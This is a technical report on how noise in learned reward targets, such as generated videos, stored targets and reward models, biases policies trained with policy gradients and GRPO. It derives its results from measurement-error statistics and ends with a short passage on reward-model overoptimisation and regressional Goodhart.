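# How noise in learned reward targets biases the policies trained on them

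## Measurement error in regression and rewards based on a target

In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of an AI system's outputs a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that outputs with high rewards become more common. In many cases the reward measures how close the output came to a target, such as a reference movement for a robot, a reference picture, or an answer key. The targets often come from another AI model, and they contain errors. Some of these errors only make training slower and less steady, but others shift what the system learns in a predictable direction, and further training does not remove the shift.

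Statisticians studied a closely related problem long before anyone trained an AI system. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) traces it to the 1880s. The statistical problem is how errors in data affect the slope of a line fitted to them, and the answer depends on which data are wrong.

### Noise in the outcome and noise in an input

A regression estimates how much an outcome changes when an input changes. Least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the data points. Given plenty of data, its slope comes to

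slope = covariance of input and outcome ÷ variance of input

where variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means.

Suppose the recorded outcomes contain random errors unrelated to the input. These errors don't change the numerator of the slope, the covariance between input and outcome, on average. The denominator is the variance of the input, which doesn't depend on the outcome, so the estimated slope is still right on average. The errors do scatter the points more widely around the line, which, as Hausman describes, makes the estimate less precise, but more data can restore the precision.

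Noise in the input also leaves the top of the fraction unchanged, but it increases the bottom, because noisy readings spread out more than the true values do. If the true inputs have variance 4, the noise has variance 1 and the true slope is 2, then the covariance is 2 × 4 = 8, the readings have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and least squares returns a slope of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. The slope shrinks towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation or regression dilution. It shrinks by a factor of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, the reliability ratio, which is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, gives the general rule that the slope for the observed input equals the reliability ratio times the slope for the true input.

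When the true values and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, high readings come disproportionately from cases where the noise was positive, so the true value behind a reading of 5 averages only 4. The outcome then averages 8, which again gives a slope of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. This attenuated slope is therefore right for predicting outcomes from future readings that are equally noisy, but anyone planning to change the true input needs the slope of 2.

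Neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the attenuation. As van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*, larger samples bring the estimate closer to its expected value, but that value is itself wrong. To test a more flexible model, the astronomer Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples of the relation "outcome equals twice the input", with noise in the inputs. Without attenuation, the slope of its predictions against the true outcomes would be 1. The slope was about 0.9 when the noise was a third as large as the spread of the true inputs, about 0.5 when the two were equal, and about 0.1 when the noise was roughly three times the spread. The formula for a straight line gives the same figures, although the network had more than 4,000 parameters.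 Penalising large weights, a common guard against overfitting, made no difference. Ting also notes that this kind of compression would persist with perfect labels (the outcomes in a training set), although people tend to blame it on noisy ones.

Attenuation, which Hausman calls the "iron law of econometrics", has several exceptions. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that the law concerns averages over many repetitions of a study, so any one dataset can overstate an effect by chance. It also assumes that the noise in the input is unrelated to the outcome. If the noise is in a control variable (something the analyst holds constant, such as age) rather than the input of interest, the estimated effect can be biased in either direction.

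The rule for errors in the outcome also has an exception, which applies to any reward that is simply right or wrong. When the outcome is a yes or a no, a true yes can only be misrecorded as a no, so the error depends on the true outcome and cannot average out to zero. In Hausman's model, the chance of a recorded yes is the false-positive rate plus J times the chance of a true yes, where J is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, and a real rise from 30% to 80% is recorded as a rise from 31% to 66%. Ignoring the errors biases the estimate, but an analyst who includes both rates in the model can still recover the true effect, provided that the rates add up to less than 1.

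### Classical error and Berkson error

The input noise in the example above is classical error, in which observed value = true value + noise, and the noise is unrelated to the true value. An imprecise instrument produces this kind of error. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950, true value = observed value + noise, and the noise is unrelated to the *observed* value.

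Berkson error typically arises when researchers assign the same value to every member of a group. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* cites work on exposure to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, in which people without their own measurement were assigned the average for their area. Each person's true exposure then varies around the assigned value. According to *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, the true values vary more than the observed values under Berkson error, and the reverse is true under classical error, which gives one way to tell the two apart.

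Berkson error does not bias the slope. The outcome is 2 × (observed value + noise) + scatter, which equals 2 × observed value + (2 × noise + scatter), so the noise only adds to the scatter in the outcome. If the observed values have variance 4 and the noise has the same variance as before, 1, the covariance between the observed values and the outcome is 2 × 4 = 8. Dividing by the variance of the observed values gives a slope of 8 / 4 = 2, the true value. In the radon case, this depends on the area averages being exact and on exposures varying equally within each area.

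The distinction also applies to model predictions. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the plausible values given its input, and the truth then scatters around that prediction, which is the Berkson pattern. Mistyped labels and sensor jitter produce something closer to classical error. The size of the errors in a set of generated targets is therefore not enough to tell whether they do damage.

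### Correcting for the error

The simplest correction divides the attenuated slope by the reliability ratio, which here gives 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2. If researchers don't know the ratio, they can measure some of the subjects a second time and estimate it as the slope of the second measurement on the first. The corrected slope is less precise than the uncorrected one. In Berglund's example, the input is the blood insulin level after fasting and the outcome is the body's sensitivity to insulin. The uncorrected slope was −0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to −0.39. With repeat measurements on 2% of the participants, the corrected slope was −0.57, with an interval from −0.78 to −0.36, about five times as wide.

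Deconvolution goes further than correcting a slope and recovers a whole distribution or curve. Adding independent noise to a quantity blurs its distribution. The blurring takes a simple form after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a distribution as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. As Kato and Sasaki (2017) explain in *Uniform confidence bands for nonparametric errors-in-variables regression*, the transform of the observed values at each frequency equals the transform of the true values times the transform of the noise. Dividing by the noise's transform and transforming back gives the distribution of the true values, and a similar division gives the regression curve. Because the noise's transform falls towards zero at high frequencies, the division magnifies small sampling errors there, so in practice statisticians cut the high frequencies off. Bell-shaped noise is about the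 worst case. *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables* (2019) cites the classic result that, without repeat measurements, accuracy then improves only with the logarithm of the sample size. If the error falls as one over that logarithm, going from a thousand observations to a million halves it, while an ordinary average would become about 32 times more accurate. The method also requires the distribution of the noise. Camirand Lemyre, Carroll and Delaigle (2025), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation of a Long-Term Trend from Repeated Semicontinuous Data*, estimate it from several one-day reports of what the same person ate, in order to recover the distribution of long-term intake across a population. Deconvolution does not identify which individual readings were too high, or by how much.

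An instrument is a variable that is related to the badly measured input but not to the error in it or to the unexplained scatter in the outcome. The analyst divides the covariance of the instrument and the outcome by the covariance of the instrument and the noisy input, rather than dividing by the variance of the noisy input. The noise is unrelated to the instrument, so it drops out of both covariances. A second measurement of the input can serve as the instrument if its error is independent. In the running example, its covariance with the outcome is 8 and its covariance with the first measurement is 4, so the analyst can recover the slope of 2 without knowing the noise variance. Hausman describes studies of household budgets that use a family's spending in the next quarter in this way. He warns that an instrument only weakly related to the input can leave a substantial bias in samples of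 realistic size, and that the reported margins of error may not reflect it. He also warns that the standard instrumental-variable method fails when the relation is curved, because the noise no longer separates cleanly from the true input. Curved relations need other estimators, which use repeat measurements or stronger assumptions about the instrument.

### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

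A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose outputs or actions. It is usually a neural network, and in each situation it assigns a probability to every possible output. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the output is text; for a robot, they might be a camera image and an arm movement. Training looks for the network parameters that maximize the average reward.

Policy-gradient methods do this by trial. The system draws an output from the policy and the reward program scores it. The training procedure then works out which small change to the parameters would make that output more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. Averaged over many draws, these moves point in the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest:

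gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output)

Training uses only the reward's numerical value, so any program can supply the reward, including one that calls another AI model. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less erratic. Random errors in the reward also cancel on average, as outcome noise does in a regression, provided they average to zero for every output.

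Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its constant from the data. For each prompt the system draws a group of outputs and scores them all. From each reward the method subtracts the group's mean reward, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation (the square root of the variance):

adjusted reward = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

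If one of four answers to a maths question earns 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rewarded answer gets an adjusted reward of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The policy then shifts towards the rewarded answer, with a limit on the size of each update. An error that adds the same amount to all four rewards, or doubles them all, leaves the adjusted rewards unchanged. If all four answers get the same reward, their differences from the mean are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

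Noise still affects the adjusted rewards through the division by the standard deviation. Independent noise in the rewards increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the adjusted rewards. In a large group whose true rewards have variance 4, noise of variance 1 multiplies the average adjusted reward of a given output by the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. This calculation assumes that the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the outputs. Under that assumption, the shrinking doesn't change the ranking of the outputs. The effect resembles attenuation, but it makes the step for that prompt smaller without changing its direction.

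### Rewards that measure distance from a target

Write t for the true target, the output that the designer wants, and y for the output that the policy produces. The reward program rarely has t. It has an observed target T, which a model generated, an algorithm estimated or a person wrote down:

T = t + u

The difference u is the target noise, whether or not it averages to zero. A distance reward rises as y gets closer to T. The simplest is the negative of the distance between them, but a similarity score also works. For a video or an image, t, T and u are long lists of numbers, one for each pixel or each feature that a network extracts.

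A generated video can serve as the target for a robot. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, have a video model produce a clip of a task, such as picking an object out of a bin, from a written description and a starting image. At intervals during training a network compresses this clip and the simulated robot's own recent camera frames into two lists of numbers, and part of the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, a measure of how nearly they point the same way. Here t would be a clip of the task done properly, and u covers everything the video model got wrong, for instance a grip that could not hold the object. Adding the generated targets raised the score on the bin task from 398 to 822, so imperfect targets can plainly be useful. The experiment is weak evidence on bias, though, because the total reward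 also included the simulator's own reward for doing the task, which does not depend on the generated clip. (The policy learned by a method other than GRPO.)

The target can also be a picture by a stronger model. A small image generator and a larger teacher receive the same prompt, and the small one gets more reward the closer its picture is to the teacher's. If the teacher tends to draw hands with six fingers, the sixth finger is part of u and appears in the target for most prompts that involve a hand.

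With an answer key, the distance to the target has only two values, match and no match. On a maths problem, for example, the policy earns 1 if its answer matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. If the recorded answer is wrong, the right answer earns 0 (a false negative) and any answer that reproduces the mistake earns 1 (a false positive). This kind of noise does not average to zero, for the same reason that applied to misrecorded yes-or-no outcomes.

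The regression results suggest two different expectations for such rewards, depending on whether target noise behaves like noise in an outcome or like noise in an input. Training pulls the policy's outputs towards T much as least squares pulls a line towards the recorded outcomes, and noise in outcomes only reduces precision. But T is also an input to the reward program, and u passes through a distance function before it reaches the policy, so errors that average to zero in the target need not average to zero in the reward. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) gives an example of input noise affecting a system that learns to act. Its learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward, but has only an error-prone prediction of the circumstances in which it is choosing, so its estimate of how the reward depends on those circumstances suffers from ordinary attenuation.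 In that problem, however, the noise is in what the learner sees before it acts, while in a distance reward it is in what the finished output has to match.

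## Calculation: targets redrawn with fresh noise

Suppose the reward program draws a new value of the target noise u each time it scores an output. No single error then lasts long enough for the policy to learn it. Over many updates, the policy responds to the expected reward, which is the reward averaged over u, and successful training brings it to the output with the highest expected reward. The bias is the gap between that output and the true target t. Errors that stay fixed during training behave differently, and the next section covers them.

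Algebra is enough to find the best output, which depends on how the reward measures distance. Some of this algebra appears in papers about training on noisy data. Results below without a named source were calculated for this report. Unless noted otherwise, these calculations assume that the output y is a single number, that the policy can produce any value of y, and that the noise has the same distribution whatever the policy does.

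### Squared distance

Since T = t + u, the difference inside the brackets of the reward −(y − T)² splits into two parts:

y − T = (y − t − E[u]) − (u − E[u])

where E[u] is the average of the noise. The first part depends on the output, and the second averages to zero. Squaring them also produces a cross term, which averages to zero as well, and this leaves

expected reward = −(y − t − E[u])² − Var(u)

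The variance of the noise, Var(u), lowers the expected reward of every output by the same amount, so the best output is t + E[u]. If the noise averages to zero, the best output is exactly t, however large the noise is. If the noise averages 0.5, the policy ends up 0.5 too high, and more training does not correct this.

Zero-mean noise doesn't change the ranking of outputs, including which one is best. A robot arm that can't quite reach t still settles on the closest position it can reach, and an energy penalty still trades off against accuracy at the same rate. Target noise under squared distance therefore behaves like noise in the outcome of a regression.

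Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) call this property trivial and "at first sight, useless" in *Noise2Noise*, but they use it to train networks to clean up grainy photographs. Such a network normally learns from pairs of a grainy picture and a clean one, but they replaced the clean picture with a second grainy copy. On three standard sets of test images, the network trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels (a measure of closeness to the clean picture, where higher is better) and the network trained on noisy targets scored 31.61. These networks learned directly from the squared error rather than by trial and error from a reward, but the best output is the same either way because the reward is the squared error with a minus sign.

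The average of several good targets can be a bad target. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), a generator returns each target half the time, and the reward is the negative squared distance between the output and the target. An output of +1 earns 0 on half the draws and −4 on the other half, an average of −2. An output of 0 earns −1 every time. The reward therefore favors driving straight at the obstacle, even though no target was 0. The same effect makes pictures blurry. Lehtinen and colleagues explain that a network trained with squared error to enlarge small photographs learns the average of all the sharp pictures that fit the small one.

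### Absolute distance

If the reward is −|y − T|, raising y slightly moves it closer to every target above it and further from every target below it by the same amount. The gains and losses balance when half of the targets lie on each side, so the best output is the median of the observed targets.

For symmetric noise with mean zero, the median of the noisy target is also t, so the policy still settles on t. For lopsided noise, the policy misses t even though the errors average to zero. For example, exponential noise with mean 1, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare, has a median of ln 2, about 0.69. Subtracting 1 centres the noise at mean zero and moves its median to about −0.31, so the policy ends up 0.31 too low. This happens because most draws of the target are somewhat too low and a few are much too high, but absolute distance gives the large errors no extra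 weight.

That is an advantage when the large errors are plain mistakes. Lehtinen and colleagues covered photographs with random text and trained a network to remove it, again without any clean pictures. Squared error pulled the results towards grey, the average colour of the text. Absolute error recovered the original colours, because most pixels in the targets still had them. In a harder test, they replaced a share of the pixels with random colours. Absolute error worked well until that share passed 50%, after which its results also drifted towards grey. A third measure, which approximates the mode (the most common value), showed little bias even with 90% of the pixels replaced.

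### Distances between transformed targets

Many reward programs transform the output and the target before comparing them, for example by adjusting the brightness of two pictures or by running both through a network. Zero-mean noise in the target generally doesn't have mean zero after a curved transformation. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, work out the result for squared distance. If the transformation g always rises or always falls, the best output y satisfies

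g(y) = E[g(T)]

If the transformation is a logarithm and targets of 1 and 100 appear equally often, the best output is 10, while the average target is 50.5. Lehtinen and colleagues saw this kind of bias when they removed noise from computer-generated scenes with a few extremely bright pixels. When they compressed the brightness of the noisy targets before the comparison, the cleaned-up pictures were visibly too dark.

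Dividing the squared error by the square of the output is another way to keep bright pixels from dominating, but it pushes the output in the opposite direction. Tinits and Mann find that the best output is then approximately the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean, so a target with mean 10 and variance 20 gives 12. Lehtinen and colleagues avoid this bias by treating the divisor as a constant when they compute the gradient. Policy-gradient training has no direct counterpart to that fix because it uses only the reward's numerical value.

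Cosine similarity, which scores the robot clips in the earlier video example, also fits this pattern. The squared distance between two lists of numbers, each scaled to length 1, equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The best output therefore points in the direction of the average scaled target, and noise that is symmetric around the true direction does not bias it. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) use such rewards to train a fast image generator to match a slower teacher. The teacher's sampling is partly random, so each reference picture is one draw among many. They note that drawing a new reference for every output gives the same objective as sharing one between outputs. This is true on average over the draws, but a reference kept throughout training introduces a fixed error.

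### Exponential rewards

Systems that train robots to copy movements commonly use a reward of the form

exp(−(y − T)² ÷ 2s²)

which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The width s sets how quickly it falls. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, with different weights for different points on a humanoid robot's body. So do Petrík, Tapaswi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Manipulation Skills via Approximate State Estimation from Real Videos*, whose robot gripper learns from estimated positions of hands and objects in video clips.

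Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance v. Averaging the reward over the noise spreads its bell shape out and lowers it:

expected reward = √(s² ÷ (s² + v)) × exp(−(y − t)² ÷ 2(s² + v))

The peak stays at t, so a policy trained on this reward alone still learns the true target. But the peak is flatter: its curvature, which determines how much reward a small error loses, is (s²/(s² + v))^(3/2) times its value without noise. When s and v are both 1, this factor is about 0.35.

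A flatter peak means that a second reward term can move the best output further from the target. Robot rewards usually have several extra terms, such as penalties for fast or jerky movement. Take s = v = 1 and subtract an effort penalty of 0.1y². Near the peak, the noiseless reward pulls the output towards t with strength t − y, while the penalty pulls it towards zero with strength 0.2y. These balance at y = t/1.2, or about 0.83t. Noise weakens the first pull to 0.35(t − y), which moves the best output to about 0.64t. These figures hold for small t. The drop is larger for a target further out. With t = 3, the best output falls from 2.43 to 1.51.

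This effect resembles attenuation but has a different mechanism. Its size depends on the noise relative to the width of the reward, not on the spread of the true targets. If the squared-distance reward −½(y − t)² replaces the exponential and the effort penalty stays the same, the output is 0.83t with or without zero-mean noise.

The same flattening shifts priorities between parts of a movement. If the reward adds separate exponential terms for a hand and a foot, with equal weights and widths, and only the foot's target has noise of variance s², a small error in the hand lowers the expected reward about 2.8 times as much as an equal error in the foot, so a robot that can't match both targets will favour the hand.

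Lopsided noise moves the peak of the average reward. A narrow exponential reward is high only when the output is very close to the target, so the policy learns to output the most common target. A wide exponential reward behaves much like squared distance. The table gives the best output under each reward for the two kinds of noise used above: exponential noise with mean 1, centred on zero, and a generator that returns −1 or +1 equally often.

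| Reward | Bias under centred exponential noise | Best output for targets of −1 or +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, s = 3 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Exponential, s = 1 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Exponential, s = 0.1 | −0.82 | −1 or +1 |
| Absolute distance | −0.31 | anything from −1 to +1 |

Petrík and colleagues rely on the narrow case when they average exponential rewards over several videos of the same action and state that the policy "learns to mimic the most common trajectory and not the averaged trajectory". By the calculation here, that depends on the width s. With two equally common targets at −1 and +1, the expected reward has two separate peaks only if s is below 1. For any larger width, the policy goes to the middle.

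### Noise that depends on what the policy does

The result for squared distance assumes that Var(u) is the same for every output. This assumption can easily fail in a task with many steps, because the policy influences the situations in which the reward program produces a target. A robot arm may block the camera used to estimate the target, or a video model may give steady predictions for slow movements and erratic ones for fast movements. The variance term then differs between outputs, so the policy optimizes it too.

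Suppose the policy can do a task in two ways, and the target noise has variance 0.04 in one and 0.25 in the other. If the quiet way has a true squared error of 0.20 and the noisy way has none, their expected rewards are −0.24 and −0.25. The policy learns the quiet way, although it is worse. Any true gap of less than 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 can disappear like this. When the variance changes smoothly with the output, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best output of

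y = t − ½ × (rate at which the variance rises with y)

so a variance that rises by 0.2 for each unit of y leaves the output 0.1 too low. The noise can average to zero in every situation and the bias still occurs. More data does not remove it, and neither does subtracting the group's mean reward, because the variance differs between outputs within the group.

Some methods deliberately use the variability of predictions to steer policies. *Diffusion Reward* (2023) measures how varied a video model's predictions are, given what the robot has just done, and gives more reward when they vary less. The idea is that a model trained on expert videos makes more consistent predictions when the behaviour resembles an expert's. Variability is informative in that method, but in a distance reward it affects the score unintentionally, and a situation may be noisy for reasons unrelated to skill.

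A related problem arises when the reward is the log-probability that a video model assigns to what the robot did. Even behaviour that follows the model's predictions perfectly earns less, on average, where many continuations are possible. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives that matching the whole distribution of expert behaviour requires a second reward term, which favours variety in the policy's own behaviour. In the ideal case, this term cancels the advantage of predictable situations.

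### Policies that see the noisy target

So far the policy has had no access to T. But a robot that copies arbitrary movements has to receive the movement as an input, so both the input and the reward contain noise. What the policy learns depends on whether the errors in the two are the same.

As in the regression example, the true targets have mean zero and variance 4, the noise has variance 1, and both are normally distributed. The policy sees T and chooses y, and the reward is the negative squared distance.

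If the reward uses the same draw of T that the policy sees, the best rule is y = T. The policy copies the noisy target and gets a perfect reward of 0, while its average squared error against the true target is 1. If the policy later receives clean targets, it reproduces them exactly.

If the reward instead uses the true target, or a second draw whose noise is independent of the first, the best rule is to output 0.8T, the average true target given the observed one, as in the regression example, rather than to copy T. This lowers the average squared error against the true target from 1 to 0.8, so shrinking is the right response as long as the inputs stay equally noisy. Given clean targets, however, the policy produces 0.8t and undershoots every movement by 20%. This is ordinary attenuation, and squared distance does not prevent it because the noise causing it is in the policy's input.

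In between, the two draws share part of their error, as they might when the same model generates both. The multiplier is then

(variance of t + covariance of the two errors) ÷ (variance of t + variance of the noise in the input)

With a covariance of 0.5, it is 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9. So a small undershoot on clean targets may mean that the noise was small, or that the errors in the input and the reward were largely the same.

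The photograph experiments of Lehtinen and colleagues use the independent arrangement, with one grainy copy as the input and another as the target. For a picture, the equivalent of shrinking is smoothing, which is what a program for removing grain should do. In robotics, the reward often uses cleaner data than the policy will receive in use. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* describes a policy that learns from motion-capture recordings, with noise added to its inputs, and later follows movements reconstructed from generated videos. To the extent that the added noise affects the target positions, the calculation predicts some shrinking. The amount of shrinking would suit the noise in training, which may differ from the noise in use. If the noise variance rose from 1 to 4, the best multiplier would be 0.5, but the policy would still apply 0.8.

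### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When GRPO scores a group of outputs with a distance reward, the program can draw a separate target for each output or one target for the whole group.

A shared draw makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose two outputs lie about 1 away from t and differ by 0.1, and the noise is normal with variance 1. Their expected rewards under squared distance differ by 0.2. With separate draws, the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5. With a shared draw, the standard deviation is 0.2, because most of the error is common to both rewards and cancels.

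Combining a shared draw with GRPO's division by the standard deviation introduces a bias. Write m for the group's average output and dᵢ for the amount by which output i differs from it. The reward of output i is

−(m + dᵢ − T)² = −(T − m)² + 2(T − m)dᵢ − dᵢ²

If the outputs vary little compared with their distance from the target, the last term is negligible. Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, which is the same for all outputs. What remains is 2(T − m)dᵢ, and its standard deviation within the group is 2|T − m| times the standard deviation of the outputs. Dividing one by the other gives

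adjusted reward ≈ ± dᵢ ÷ (standard deviation of the outputs)

with a plus sign if T lies above m and a minus sign if it lies below. The distance to the target has cancelled. For outputs of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, a target of 1 gives adjusted rewards of −1.24, 0.04 and 1.20, and a target of 10 gives −1.23, 0.00 and 1.22.

Every draw therefore pulls the policy towards itself with nearly the same strength, as it would if the reward were an absolute distance. The pulls balance when half the draws lie on each side of the policy, so the policy settles at the median target even though the reward is a squared distance. With the centred exponential noise, the policy ends up 0.31 too low. Symmetric noise causes no bias, because its median and mean are equal.

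The approximation weakens when the outputs vary more. If the outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ and the group is large, the average pull is proportional to

(T − m) ÷ √((T − m)² + τ²/2)

A target's pull grows with distance when the target is much closer than τ, as it should under squared distance, and levels off when the target is much further away. With τ = 1 and the same exponential noise, the bias is about −0.2. Policies usually become less varied during training, so the size of the bias tends to grow towards the full 0.31.

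Forecasting provides a direct test. The true target is the probability of an event, and the observed target is the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1. The difference between them averages to zero. Squared distance alone should lead the policy to the true probability. With the division, the policy should drift to the median outcome, which is 0 or 1, whichever is more common.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this drift in simulated questions whose true probabilities they had set. With the division, the trained predictions went to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted the results of gene experiments, the gaps were 0.292 and 0.036.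 Their reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For squared distance, they only calculated the adjusted rewards, which showed a similar distortion.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with squared distance in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using 10,000 prediction-market questions and groups of four forecasts. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts on later questions were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 1, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares don't measure the bias, but the change is in the direction the calculation predicts.

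*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for large groups, covering questions with more than two possible outcomes. The division acts as if each outcome's true probability had first been divided by the spread of the rewards that the group would receive under that outcome. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the forecasts cluster tightly around that value. The forecasts are 0.3 away from the target if the event happens and 0.7 away if it doesn't, so the spreads are in the ratio 3 to 7. The weights become 0.7 ÷ 3 and 0.3 ÷ 7, which makes the apparent probability 0.84. As the forecasts rise towards 0.84, the ratio becomes more extreme, and they keep rising until they reach 1. Ye and colleagues note that with three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the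 probability forecasts worse but had little effect on how often the top-rated outcome was correct.

The problem is specific to graded rewards. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that when each answer to a question is either right or wrong, the division changes the size of the average update for that question but not its direction. For other rewards, the paper gives a counterexample with three actions that have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, are equally likely at the start, and are sampled in groups of two. The division leaves only the sign of the difference between two rewards, so the gap between 3 and 1 counts the same as the gap between 1 and 0. The correct average update makes the middle action less likely, but the normalized update leaves its probability unchanged.

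There may be no simple formula for group sizes between two and very large. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a different problem, in which rewards include a bonus for variety instead of measuring distance to a noisy target. Training there settles at a balance between two answers. The division shifted that balance by up to 0.19, and the shift did not rise or fall steadily with group size. A trained model with 9 billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the numerical predictions.

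Drawing a separate target for each output would avoid the pull towards the median in large groups, because the standard deviation would be nearly the same whatever targets were drawn. But comparisons between outputs would be much noisier, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies such noise when the true differences between outputs are small. Tighkhorshid and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a batch that mixes many prompts. No single target has much influence on that divisor, so the pull stays roughly proportional to distance. Turtel and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues, instead keep the shared target and drop the division. The choice affects current systems such as *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with GRPO on the squared distance between a predicted probability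 and the outcome.

### From the best output to a trained policy

The algebra identifies the output with the highest expected reward, but it doesn't show whether training reaches that output or how long it takes. In the photograph experiments, noisy targets did not slow training. Lehtinen and colleagues attribute this to independent errors in neighbouring pixels, which largely cancel when the network combines the gradients from about 65,000 pixels. When errors extended across neighbouring pixels, learning was slower, but the final quality differed by no more than 0.1 decibels. With computer-generated scenes, training on noisy targets took about twice as long to reach the same score, and they expected some difference to remain because they had a limited set of targets. A policy trained by reward receives one number for a whole picture, with no separate gradient for each pixel, so the photograph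 results may be too optimistic for it.

Removing a bias can also cause problems that no formula for the best output predicts. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, some of the model's answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They add that dropping it is safer for forecasts, where the squared distance never exceeds 1, than for tasks where errors have no upper limit. There, a single wildly wrong target can dominate an update.

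Most importantly, the calculations assume that a video model's errors average to zero, differ on every draw and are equally large for all behaviour. Whether a real generator's errors meet these conditions has to be measured. An image model that regularly gives hands six fingers, for example, has errors that do not average to zero.

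## Calculation: errors fixed before the policy is trained

Many systems generate each target once and store it. Others train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output, and freeze it before the policy starts to learn. In both cases the error stays the same throughout training. Unlike fresh noise, a fixed error pushes the policy the same way at every update, and longer training only makes the policy fit the error more closely. As in the previous section, results without a named source are this report's own calculations.

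### Stored targets

Under squared distance, a stored target T = t + u gives the reward

−(y − T)² = −(y − t)² + 2u(y − t) − u²

The first term is the true reward and the last is a constant. The middle term rewards the policy for moving in the direction of the error. With fresh zero-mean noise this term averages to zero, but the error in a stored target never changes, so the policy settles at t + u.

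Storing several targets for the same situation reduces the error in the policy. If the program stores 25 targets with independent errors and draws one at random for each update, the policy settles at their average, whose error is typically a fifth of a single target's.

Errors can also cancel between situations, because a policy applies what it learns in one situation to others. Suppose a policy follows a linear rule with p adjustable parameters, fitted by least squares to n stored targets whose errors are independent and have equal variance. On average, a share p/n of the noise variance ends up in the policy's outputs. With 1,000 targets, that is 1% for a rule with 10 parameters and all of it for a rule with 1,000. Large neural networks have enough parameters to copy every error, but may not if training stops early. Going over the same targets again doesn't lower the share. Adding targets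 lowers it only if their errors are independent, and a generator's recurring mistakes are not.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A reward model's error varies from output to output. Training a policy to produce high-scoring outputs therefore favours those whose errors happen to be positive.

If 100 candidate outputs have true values and errors that are all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their scores (true value plus error) have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for half of the best score on average. The output with the best score therefore has an average true value of only 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the scores had no error.

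The factor of one half is the reliability ratio, 1 ÷ (1 + 1). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, bell-shaped values and errors:

expected true value = mean true value + reliability ratio × (score − mean score)

The same rule turned a reading of 5 into an average true value of 4 in the regression example.

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that the option with the highest estimated value is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In their example with three options, the average shortfall is 0.85 when all three are equally good, 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, according to the figures in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*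 (2007).

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the same effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that nothing breaks down in this case, because the relation between score and true value still holds. The calculation supports the objection. If the search covers 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the best score rises to 5.45 and the true value of that output rises to 2.72. The score exaggerates the true value by a larger amount, but more searching still finds better outputs.

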